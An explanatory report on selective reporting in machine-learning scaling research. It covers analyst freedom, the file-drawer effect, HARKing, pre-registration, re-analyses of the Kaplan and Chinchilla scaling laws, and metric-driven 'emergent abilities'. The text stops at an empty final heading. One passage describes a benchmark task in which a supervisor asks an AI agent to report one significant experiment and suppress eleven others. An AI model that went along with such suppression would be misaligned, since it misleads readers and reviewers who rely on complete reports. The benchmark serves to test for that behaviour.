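# Selective scale reporting and pre-registration in machine learning research

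## What researchers can choose when they report results across model sizes

Selective scale reporting means describing how a machine learning result changes with model size from only part of the evidence, when another equally defensible selection would have given a different picture. Much planning in the field relies on such descriptions, because training a large language model costs too much to repeat many times. Researchers instead train small models, measure how performance changes with size, and extrapolate. Medicine and psychology adopted pre-registration to counter selective reporting. Researchers who pre-register a study write down what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they have any results.

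A scaling claim is a statement that some effect grows, holds or disappears as models get larger. The most exact scaling claims take the form of a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from its size, training data or compute. A simple version uses size alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^a

Here L is the loss, the error a language model makes in predicting held-out text (lower is better). N is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. A determines how much loss a model of a given size has above E, and the exponent a determines how quickly that extra loss shrinks as N grows. Researchers know N and measure L, and they find E, A and a by fitting the curve to their training runs.

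The formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced the Chinchilla model. Their version also has a term for the amount of training data. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4 and a at 0.34, and they interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model could remove. Without the data term, these values give a loss of about 2.46 for a model with 100 million parameters, 2.04 for one billion and 1.85 for ten billion. Each tenfold increase in size divides the part of the loss above E by about 2.2, so the improvements shrink and the curve flattens toward 1.69.

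A curve with three unknowns can pass exactly through three points, so results from three model sizes can't test whether the formula is wrong. Adding more sizes makes a test possible, but it also gives the author more results to choose from when reporting.

### The choices open to an author

In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and then refitted scaling laws, changing one decision at a time. They used their own models, with 12 million to one billion parameters, and data from two earlier projects. Every decision they varied affected the fitted law.

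The most visible choice is which model sizes to include. Budgets limit how large the models can be, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained models with more than two billion parameters. Researchers sometimes drop their smallest models as outliers, often with good reason, since very small models can behave differently from larger ones. When Li and colleagues kept only their models of up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of training data to model size changed sharply.

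Researchers also choose which checkpoints to use, meaning copies of a model saved during training. One paper may use only the final checkpoint and another the median of the last few. Hoffmann and colleagues used the last 15 percent. Li and colleagues found that using intermediate checkpoints sometimes made their fits more stable, but the benefit was unreliable and depended on their other decisions. Only 29 of the 51 papers state which checkpoints they used.

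Researchers can also choose the metric. A hard metric counts an answer as right or wrong, while a soft metric measures the probability the model assigned to the right answer. As models get larger, the probability they assign to the right answer can rise long before they get the answer right, so their scores can stay flat on a hard metric while improving steadily on a soft one.

Two runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting value, end with somewhat different scores. An author who does one run per size cannot tell whether a bend in the curve is real or due to chance. Doing five runs per size lets the author choose whether to report the mean or the best score.

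Tuning effort is harder for a reader to see. Before training, researchers set hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best learning rate changes with model size. In the runs by Li and colleagues, it was 0.004 for the 12-million-parameter models and 0.001 for the largest. Using one rate for all sizes changed the fitted law dramatically, because no single rate suits every size. Uneven tuning can also distort a comparison between a new technique and a baseline, the standard method it is meant to beat. If researchers tune the technique at every size but reuse old settings for the baseline, the measured advantage includes the effect of the extra tuning. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite several earlier studies that traced reported gains to hyperparameter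 changes rather than to the proposed idea.

A common response is to try many settings and keep the best run. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps the lowest-loss run for each combination of model size and data before fitting the Chinchilla formula. This is sensible if the law is meant to describe well-tuned models. But the lowest of twenty losses will usually be below the lowest of three, so a team that tries many settings on small models and very few on large ones, which take more compute to train, will make loss appear to fall less with scale than it would with equal tuning.

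Finally, researchers choose the form of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) describes loss as a pure power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.052 and no floor E. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, without end. A formula with a floor flattens out. The two curves can be almost indistinguishable over a narrow range of sizes and separate only where the author extrapolates. Researchers also choose how to fit the formula. A fitting program searches for the best values from a starting guess, and Li and colleagues got different laws from the same data by changing the starting guesses. Of the 51 papers, 28 describe the curve-fitting method and 19 provide analysis code.

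### Three separate problems

None of the choices on that list amounts to misconduct, and most are defensible. In this report, analyst freedom means the range of defensible choices in running, analysing and reporting a study that can change its conclusion. Psychologists call it "researcher degrees of freedom", a phrase from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). To show how easily such choices can produce a false result, Simmons and his colleagues ran a real experiment in which 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the age of each participant's father, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, with a p-value of 0.040. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect; by convention, researchers call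 anything below 0.05 significant.) A song cannot change a birth date, yet they reached this result through ordinary choices that were each respectable on their own.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. They argue that it can mislead even analysts who don't search through many analyses for a result, because they may choose their only analysis based on the data. AI assistants probably make the problem worse. According to *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026), they cut the time to try another version of an analysis from hours to seconds, and by default they leave no auditable record of the versions the analyst discarded.

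Even a carefully reported paper cannot reveal other studies that went unpublished. The file-drawer effect is the distortion of a literature when failed or null studies stay unpublished. Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, described the extreme case, in which journals publish only the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance, while the 95 percent that found nothing stay in file drawers. Rosenthal also proposed calculating how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion. In scaling research, the typical case would be a team that sees a technique help at 100 million parameters, finds no benefit at seven billion, and moves on without publishing the null result. Other teams then read only about the successes at small scale.

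Not every study in a drawer does the same harm. Lishner (2021), in *Sorting the File Drawer*, separates reasons for not publishing that depend on the results from reasons that do not. A team that runs out of money before seeing any scores leaves a gap in the literature, but the gap has no particular direction. A team that stops because the gain vanished removes exactly the evidence a reader would need. (Measured rates of non-publication belong with the techniques themselves, later on.)

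Researchers can also choose their explanation after seeing the results. *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) defines hypothesizing after the results are known as presenting a hypothesis that the results suggested as though it had come before them. Suppose a team sees accuracy fall and then rise as its models grow. It may write a paper that claims to test the theory that large models overcome a bias that medium-sized ones acquire. Even if the paper includes every run and reports every number correctly, readers won't know that the team built the theory to fit the curve, so the results could not have contradicted it. Bell and Kampman extend the idea to machine learning papers whose authors try several ideas on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and publish the most promising one.

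### How many analyses one set of runs allows

Suppose a team has trained models at six sizes, with and without a new technique, and wants to know whether the technique's advantage changes with size. It has saved three checkpoints of every run and scored them on four metrics. A trend needs at least three sizes. If the team reports only adjacent sizes, it can choose among ten windows: four of three sizes, three of four, two of five and one of all six. With three checkpoints and four metrics, that makes 120 possible analyses. If the team may also leave out sizes in the middle, say because a run looked faulty, the ten windows become 42 sets of sizes and the total rises to 504. Choices of seeds, tuning budgets and the form of the curve would raise it further.

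If the advantage does not depend on size, a test at the 5 percent level will still show a trend 5 percent of the time. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, or 46 percent for twelve tests.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) is a set of benchmarks that tests AI agents on research work. In one task, the agent's supervisor wants to report one of twelve experiments, which has a p-value of 0.031, and suppress the other eleven. The usual correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. The p-value would therefore have to be below 0.0042, and 0.031 is far above that. If no real effects existed, twelve independent tests would still yield at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower about 31 percent of the time.

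The same formula gives 99.8 percent for 120 analyses, but that figure would be wrong for the team in the example because its analyses overlap. The window from the first to the fifth size and the window from the second to the sixth share four sizes. Two checkpoints of one run are the same model at two stages of training, and all four metrics are computed from the same answers. If chance has pushed one analysis toward a trend, it has probably pushed similar analyses the same way. In the extreme case, where all 120 analyses are identical, the risk is 5 percent, the same as for a single test.

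Correlated tests produce fewer false positives than the same number of independent tests, but the risk can still be high when a researcher combines several choices. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect. A researcher who measured two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, and tested each of them and their average, got at least one false positive 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for three independent tests. Their simulation of an experiment with low, medium and high conditions is closer to the case of model sizes. A researcher who could compare any two conditions or test the trend across all three got at least one false positive 12.6 percent of the time, compared with 18.5 percent for four independent tests. Combining these two choices with two more, when to stop collecting data and whether to adjust for gender, raised the rate to 60.7 percent.

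A formula that Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use for a related problem makes the dependence explicit. Take k tests in which every pair has the same correlation r, and split the luck in each test into a part G that all of them share and a part of its own. Once G is fixed, only the separate parts vary, so the tests become independent and their probabilities multiply. Averaging over G then gives

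P(at least one false positive) = 1 − average over G of Φ((z − √r·G)/√(1 − r))^k

where z is the threshold for significance (1.645 for a one-sided test at 5 percent), G follows the standard normal distribution and Φ is that distribution's cumulative probability. For twelve tests the result is 46 percent when r is 0, about 27 percent when r is 0.5 and about 12 percent when r is 0.9. Put differently, twelve tests with a correlation of 0.5 carry roughly the risk of six independent ones, and at 0.9 the risk of two or three.

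Yang and Chen write about leaderboards, the public rankings of models, where a company can score many private variants and submit only the best. Their example is the 27 variants that Meta reportedly tested before releasing Llama 4. Depending on the correlation they assume between variants, 27 variants require the same threshold as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent tries. The correlation is hard to determine even with access to the models. In one family of closely related models, it was 0.90 across all test questions pooled and 0.46 for the combined score that a leaderboard would rank by. For the team with six sizes, 120 is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent chances it had. Readers cannot work out the actual number from the published analysis alone, because they would also need the results of the other 119.

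### Pre-registration and registered reports

Pre-registration means recording a study's hypotheses, design and planned analyses, with a time stamp, before the results exist. It separates confirmatory analyses, which the researchers fixed before they saw the results, from exploratory ones, which they did not. In the example, the team might commit to all six sizes, the final checkpoint and one soft metric, and also state the number of seeds and an equal tuning budget for the technique and the baseline. It could still run the other 119 analyses if it labelled them exploratory. The final paper should disclose any deviation from the plan.

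The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes a format in which authors submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan for peer review before they collect the data. The journal decides on that basis whether to accept the paper. Reviewers later see the finished paper, but they check only whether the authors followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. They cannot reject it for having a null or uninteresting result.

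Preregistration and registered reports both address analyst freedom and HARKing, since a dated plan lets anyone compare what researchers planned with what they reported. They differ in how they address the file-drawer problem. A public preregistration shows that a study existed, which helps anyone counting missing results, but it doesn't require anyone to publish, and outside clinical trials researchers may keep their plans private. A registered report removes the journal's reason to reject a null result and most of the author's reason to hide one. Neither format affects studies that nobody registered.

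Medicine adopted registration first. A 1997 United States law required registration for trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, the general registry ClinicalTrials.gov followed in 2000, and in 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors backed registration as a condition of publication. The idea behind registered reports is older. In 1976 the psychologist Michael Mahoney proposed that journals judge manuscripts on their question and method alone, and the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of the scheme from that year until 1992 (Wiseman and Watt, 2026, *Study preregistration*). Mainstream psychology took up both practices after 2011, when a respected journal published experiments that appeared to show people seeing into the future, using methods much like those of other psychology studies. The first pre-registered studies appeared on the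 Open Science Framework, a public repository, in 2012, and the journal *Cortex* began accepting registered reports in 2013. By 2021 machine learning conferences had held several workshops for pre-registered papers.

The evidence that pre-registering a plan is enough to change researchers' behaviour is weaker than the argument for it suggests. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, leaving out registered reports. The pre-registered studies had larger samples but did not report positive results less often. By contrast, Wiseman and Watt cite three comparisons that included registered reports, and in all three the pre-registered work had fewer positive results. In the comparison with the largest gap, the rates were 44 percent for pre-registered work and 96 percent for the rest.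 Wiseman and Watt then examined a parapsychology registry whose administrators closely review every confirmatory plan and do not let researchers withdraw one after testing begins. Studies from the registry supported 16 percent of their hypotheses, against 46.6 percent for unregistered studies in the same journals.

Wiseman and Watt suggest that scrutiny explains the difference. This seems plausible, but researchers chose whether to register, and Watt co-founded the registry. Of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies, eight had yet to return results and researchers had discontinued another five, so registration did not eliminate the file-drawer problem. In medicine, where registration is routine, about a third of registered trials still show a discrepancy between the main outcome in the plan and the one in the published paper.

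Pre-registration also has a limit even when researchers follow their plan exactly. The registered analysis is still only one of 120 possible analyses, and it doesn't show whether the trend would hold for a different window of sizes or another metric. Bell and Kampman recommend what psychologists call a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report how the conclusion varies. This takes little extra compute for choices made after training, such as the window, the checkpoint and the metric. Varying learning rates and seeds requires training more models, which few teams can afford at the largest sizes.

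## Scaling-law fits that change with the runs included

A team with a fixed compute budget has to decide how large a model to train and how much text to train it on. Larger models need more computation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the same budget trains them on less text. A compute-optimal scaling law predicts which split of the budget gives the lowest loss. The two best-known laws, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, predict different splits, and other researchers only worked out why in 2024.

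### Fitting a compute-optimal law

The full Chinchilla formula has a term for data as well as one for size:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

D is the number of training tokens, and B and b do for data what A and a do for size. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so a budget of C FLOPs allows D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only variable. As N grows, the size term shrinks and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

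N* = K · (C/6)^p, where p = b/(a + b) and K = (aA/(bB))^(1/(a + b))

The exponent p determines how the recommended model size grows with the compute budget. If p is 0.5, a team with ten times the compute should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. If p is higher, more of the extra compute should go to model size.

To estimate p, a team first picks a grid of model sizes and amounts of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team also needs a rule for setting the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text per training step) at each model size. After training, it decides which checkpoints to measure, which determines how many data points each run supplies.

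Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law in three ways. In Approach 1, they followed models of fixed sizes as they trained on more text. In Approach 2, the IsoFLOP method, they trained models of several sizes with the same compute, fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. They repeated this for several budgets and fitted a straight line to the best sizes on logarithmic scales. The slope of that line is p.

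Approach 3 fits all five unknowns in the formula at once. The fitting program stops when it can no longer reduce the total mismatch between formula and data. Because it can get stuck at a mediocre answer, Hoffmann and colleagues started it from a grid of 4,500 guesses and kept the best result. Squaring all the errors would let one bad run dominate the fit, so they used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones.

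### Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues estimated p at 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. If p is 0.88, the best use of ten times the compute is a model 7.6 times as large, trained on only 1.3 times as much text. Their law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues put p at about 0.5 and concluded that existing models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The gap between the recommended model sizes grows with compute. For the compute used to train Chinchilla, Kaplan's first formula gives about 3.8 trillion parameters and the corrected one about 800 billion. Chinchilla had 70 billion, and it outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

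Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule was the cause. Training usually ends with the learning rate falling toward zero, but Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so the rate barely fell in the shorter runs. The explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes p.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 900 training runs on two datasets, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from a setup close to Kaplan's and corrected one thing at a time.

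| Setup, with corrections accumulating | p on OpenWebText2 | p on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Fit the learning rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Drop the decay; tune the optimizer settings for each size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest change came from how compute was counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the model's last layer, which omitted roughly 10 percent of the compute for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. The next change came from the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. It lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so small models needed more text than would otherwise have been best just to get past it. The batch size was also the same for every model, which meant the best small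 models trained for only a few hundred steps.

All three problems shrank as models grew, so they changed the slope of the line that the team extrapolated. Learning rate decay moved p by only about 0.03, and in the last row of the table p is close to 0.5 without any decay. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly Kaplan's scale, well below Hoffmann's. But Pearce and Song, working independently on much smaller models, also traced part of the gap to the last layer and found that decay was unnecessary.

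### The errors in Chinchilla's third fit

In the Chinchilla paper, Approaches 1 and 2 agreed with each other, but Approach 3 did not agree with them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the Approach 3 data for 245 runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then repeated the fit.

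| | E | A | B | a | b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.454 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 |

The original Approach 3 fit implies about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The new fit gives about 20, in line with the other two approaches. It also raises the estimated loss floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82.

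The original authors confirmed that the main cause was their program averaging the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it. This made each improvement look so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The same fault made their results look far too certain. They gave a confidence interval for p of 0.454 to 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Separately, the paper's text rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

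Besiroglu and colleagues also made a selection, leaving five runs out of their main fit because the losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of models with similar compute. Those five models had trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The team disclosed the exclusion and checked whether it changed the result. If the original estimates were right, the chance of a gap this large between them and the new estimates was below 10^-51 without the five runs and below 10^-35 with them.

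### Error, poor reporting and selection

Neither re-analysis found evidence that the original authors had selected results they liked. Averaging instead of summing is a programming error, rounding b is poor reporting, and a long warm-up is a design decision that suited large models better than small ones. Selection requires someone to see several results, or at least some of the data, and let that influence what to report. The published record is evidence against this. Kaplan and colleagues printed both 0.88 and 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues published Approach 3 even though it disagreed with the two methods that supported their advice, which allowed Besiroglu and colleagues to investigate it.

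Pre-registration would probably not have prevented any of these mistakes. A registered plan could have specified the same warm-up for every model size, and following it would still have produced the wrong exponent. Outsiders found the errors by repeating the work. In one case they had to read losses from the colours of dots in a plot because the numbers had not been released.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method and results in several ways and concluded that Chinchilla's guidance on splitting compute is robust.

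### What papers leave out, and what changes the fit

Readers can't check most other scaling laws this way. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 state a quantified law, but only 40 describe the model training and only 17 provide the scores or checkpoints. Fifteen don't explain how they counted parameters or compute, the detail behind the largest correction in Porian's table. Among papers that state how many data points went into each law, the number ranges from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Most of the surveyed papers report no meaningful check of the finished law. Those that do mostly train a larger model and see whether its loss falls near the curve.

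Li and colleagues refitted Porian's data and the reconstructed Chinchilla runs as well as their own. They also tested how the range of runs affects the fit. When they kept only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law predicted a best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOPs. When they kept only models with at least 22, it predicted a best ratio above 22. Both filters exclude the usual rule of thumb, 20, and each time the predicted ratio fell on the same side of 20 as the runs they had kept.

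Other decisions mattered less, or only for some data. Leaving the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, out of the compute count had very little effect. Leaving it out of the parameter count changed the law substantially for Porian's models, and the difference grew with scale. Switching between four measures of fitting error changed the law less than most other choices, though the recommended amounts of data still covered a wide range. Forcing a and b to be equal, which fixes p at 0.5, brought the law closer to the published Chinchilla law on all three datasets. This is unsurprising, since the Chinchilla paper recommended scaling size and data equally.

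The fitted law can also depend on the starting guesses. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, the program returned almost exactly the published law when it started from the published values, although the full grid of 4,500 guesses found a fit with less error. A team that starts from a famous result and looks for mistakes only when its answer differs could therefore confirm the result without testing it. On Li's own models, the full grid produced the law furthest from Chinchilla's, but that distance does not measure error because nobody knows the true law for those models.

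Li and colleagues turned these findings into a checklist with four parts:

- **The law:** its formula, its variables and the assumptions behind it.
- **Training:** the number of models, their sizes and data, how the authors counted parameters and compute, and how they set hyperparameters at each size.
- **Data collection:** the checkpoints and metric used, and any smoothing or interpolation of the scores.
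- **Fitting:** the error measure, the program and its starting values, any runs dropped as outliers, and how the authors checked the law.

A paper that answers every question on the checklist gives others enough information to repeat the fit. The checklist doesn't cover how many other fits the authors tried, or whether they chose the exclusions before or after seeing the results. It remedies poor reporting, but an author who chose fits selectively could still complete it truthfully. The same questions apply to laws fitted to benchmark scores, where the choice of metric has a larger effect.

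### Seeds and intermediate checkpoints

Chance affects results even when they are described completely. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families. They report that changing only the random seed can change a model's loss by up to 4 percent. Most published experiments on training decisions report differences of 4 to 50 percent. For example, removing duplicate text from the training data of one set of models lowered the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the training data of some 400-million-parameter models lowered it by about 4 percent. Since a different seed could produce a 4 percent difference, one run with a change and one without can't establish an improvement that small.

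A 4 percent deviation in loss is large for a scaling law. On the Chinchilla curve for size alone, growing from one billion to ten billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 0.19. A 4 percent deviation in the smaller model would be 0.08, more than two-fifths of that reduction. Typical variation is smaller than the maximum. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined six real sets of runs and simulated noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05 to match the scatter they saw.

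One unusual model can still distort a fit. In Pythia, a family of openly released models, Choshen and colleagues found that certain groups of models gave poor predictions even with larger ones added, and they cite the 2.8-billion-parameter model as an example of how much large models vary. The standard technique of leaving out each model in turn and predicting it from the others failed to identify such models. An author who drops one because the curve looks better without it may be right, but has no independent evidence for dropping it. Choshen and colleagues recommend fitting to at least five models, preferably of different sizes, so that no single seed has much influence on the fit.

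Choshen and colleagues also recommend using checkpoints from the middle of training. Many earlier teams had avoided this because a model halfway through a long run still has a high learning rate. Its loss is therefore usually worse than that of a model whose schedule was meant to end there, and the two losses are not directly comparable. Choshen and colleagues tested the approach by predicting the largest model in each family from the smaller ones. Fits that used checkpoints from throughout training predicted it substantially better than fits that used only the end of training.

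Including checkpoints in a scaling-law fit is legitimate, since each is a real model with a known size, a known amount of training and a measured loss, and adding them has improved predictions for models outside the fit. But checkpoints from one run share a seed, a data order and a set of hyperparameters. An author who treats thirty checkpoints from each of five runs as 150 independent results will therefore report too narrow a confidence interval.

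Authors must also decide how much of early training to exclude from the fit. Losses in this period are erratic, so Choshen and colleagues discard the first 10 billion tokens. For some families, including Pythia and Meta's OPT models, this cut the prediction error from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. They chose 10 billion after trying other cutoffs, which is reasonable in a study of methods. Li and colleagues, who found the benefit less reliable, dropped the first 10, 20 or 50 percent of training instead. Because several rules are defensible, authors need to state which one they used and whether they chose it before seeing the fit.

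### Bias in the standard methods

Czech and colleagues showed in 2026 that the IsoFLOP method, which Meta, DeepSeek and many others have used, can mislead even when a team makes no mistakes and its data has no noise. When a and b differ, the loss at a fixed budget rises more steeply on one side of the best model size than on the other. The fitted parabola is symmetric, so its lowest point falls slightly to one side of the true one, and the error grows with the range of sizes. Using the published Chinchilla exponents and perfect artificial data, they predicted the best amount of text for a budget of 10^24 FLOPs. The prediction was 0.3 percent too low when the models ran from half to twice the best size, and 5.1 percent too low when they ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times it. When a was three times as large as b, the wider range gave an error of 23 percent.

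A team also has to guess the best size to centre its runs on it. If the guess is wrong by the same factor at every budget, p is still correct and only K is wrong. If the guess gets further from the best size as budgets grow, p is wrong too, and the error grows the further the fit is extrapolated.

To estimate the cost, Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 data points from Meta's published chart and fitted them with both the IsoFLOP method and Approach 3. The recommended amount of training text was about 60 percent higher with IsoFLOP. If the Chinchilla formula is correct and Approach 3 gives the right answer, following the IsoFLOP recommendation would waste 6.5 percent of the training budget of the largest Llama 3 model, or about $1.4 million (90 percent interval: $0.4 million to $2.9 million). After the team filtered out badly centred runs and budgets where the losses barely curved, the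 two methods gave nearly the same result. The team had a sound reason for this filter and applied it to all six sets of runs, so the change shows how far a defensible exclusion can move a recommendation.

Czech and colleagues recommend Approach 3 or a simplified version of it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found a different weakness in Approach 3. They ran the standard search on four published sets of runs, then looked for other values of the five unknowns that fitted the data at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. This is partly because loss curves are nearly flat at large scales, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

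Some of this spread came from poor searching, since the standard fits had between 2 and 180 percent more fitting error than the best possible fit. More starting guesses did not always help, and on the Llama 3 data a grid of 32 guesses found a better fit than a grid of 3,125. But better searching doesn't remove the ambiguity, because on artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the smallest possible error still differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted. An author could try a few grids, choose the forecast they prefer, and defend it by pointing to an excellent fit.

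A smaller set of runs may be adequate for one formula and badly misleading for another. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one that borrows from Kaplan's. The Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant runs was four times as large when it was fitted to an L-shaped subset of one grid of runs as when it was fitted to the full grid. The new formula did slightly better when fitted to the subset.

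*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (Zhang, Wen and Ma, 2026) proposes a way to reduce the number of choices an author makes that readers can't see. Scaling-law fits usually keep only the best-tuned run at each size. Zhang, Wen and Ma instead trained a language model to predict loss from the full list of settings, using 3,225 runs that included badly tuned ones. The model's errors were 20 to 40 percent lower than those of the Chinchilla formula, including on runs with up to ten times the compute of any in its training data. They excluded unstable and unfinished runs, so some selection remains.

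Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting a range of forecasts. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the formula's unknowns into regions, calculates the smallest fitting error possible in each, and discards regions where that error is too far above the best found so far. The remaining regions contain every fit within a chosen distance of the best, so researchers can publish the highest and lowest forecasts among those fits. This removes the influence of the starting guesses, but the range still depends on the formula, the chosen distance and the runs included.

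## Trends that changed with the metric or the largest model tested

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, and disagreements over fitted laws are mostly about how fast it falls. Benchmark scores are less regular. A score can stay at chance level across several model sizes and then jump, or fall for a while and then recover. Whether a paper reports growth, decline or no effect can therefore depend on its metric and the largest model tested.

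### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from earlier papers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. If abilities appear this way, developers can't use tests on small models to predict what a larger one will be able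 to do.

Conclusions about scaling can depend on the largest model tested. For example, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

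In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose the right answer to a question is L tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match, a hard metric, gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so the expected score is p^L. A metric that gives partial credit might instead count the wrong tokens, which average L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

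| p | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one from each row to the next, but exact match gains less than 3 points over the first three rows and 65 points in the last step. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model with a p of 0.5 has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero, which would make it appear unable to do the task at all.

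To bring in model size, N, Schaeffer and his colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law, (c/N)^a, where c and a are constants. The probability of a correct token is then e^(−loss), which makes exact match

e^(−L·(c/N)^a)

This formula is smooth, but exact match plotted against the logarithm of N stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The climb starts at a larger N for longer answers. The formula is only an approximation because errors in real answers are not independent.

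Multiple-choice scores have a different kind of threshold, because a model gets credit only when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If its probability for the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on each question in a group of two-option questions, its score on that group rises from 0 to 100 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the same answers, replacing exact match with the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. The jumps became gradual improvements. Larger test sets also showed that every model was above chance on exact match, including those that had seemed to score zero.

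"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. The researchers could not query most of the models with reported emergent abilities, so they used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities, two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92 percent of the cases. This fits the paper's argument, although the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in small image networks, which gradually get better at classifying handwritten digits as they grow. When a network got credit only for classifying every digit in a set correctly, an apparently emergent ability appeared.

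Selection may add to the effect. Schaeffer and his colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper's total of about a million seems to be an error), and some would probably show a jump by chance.

### Replies to the metric argument

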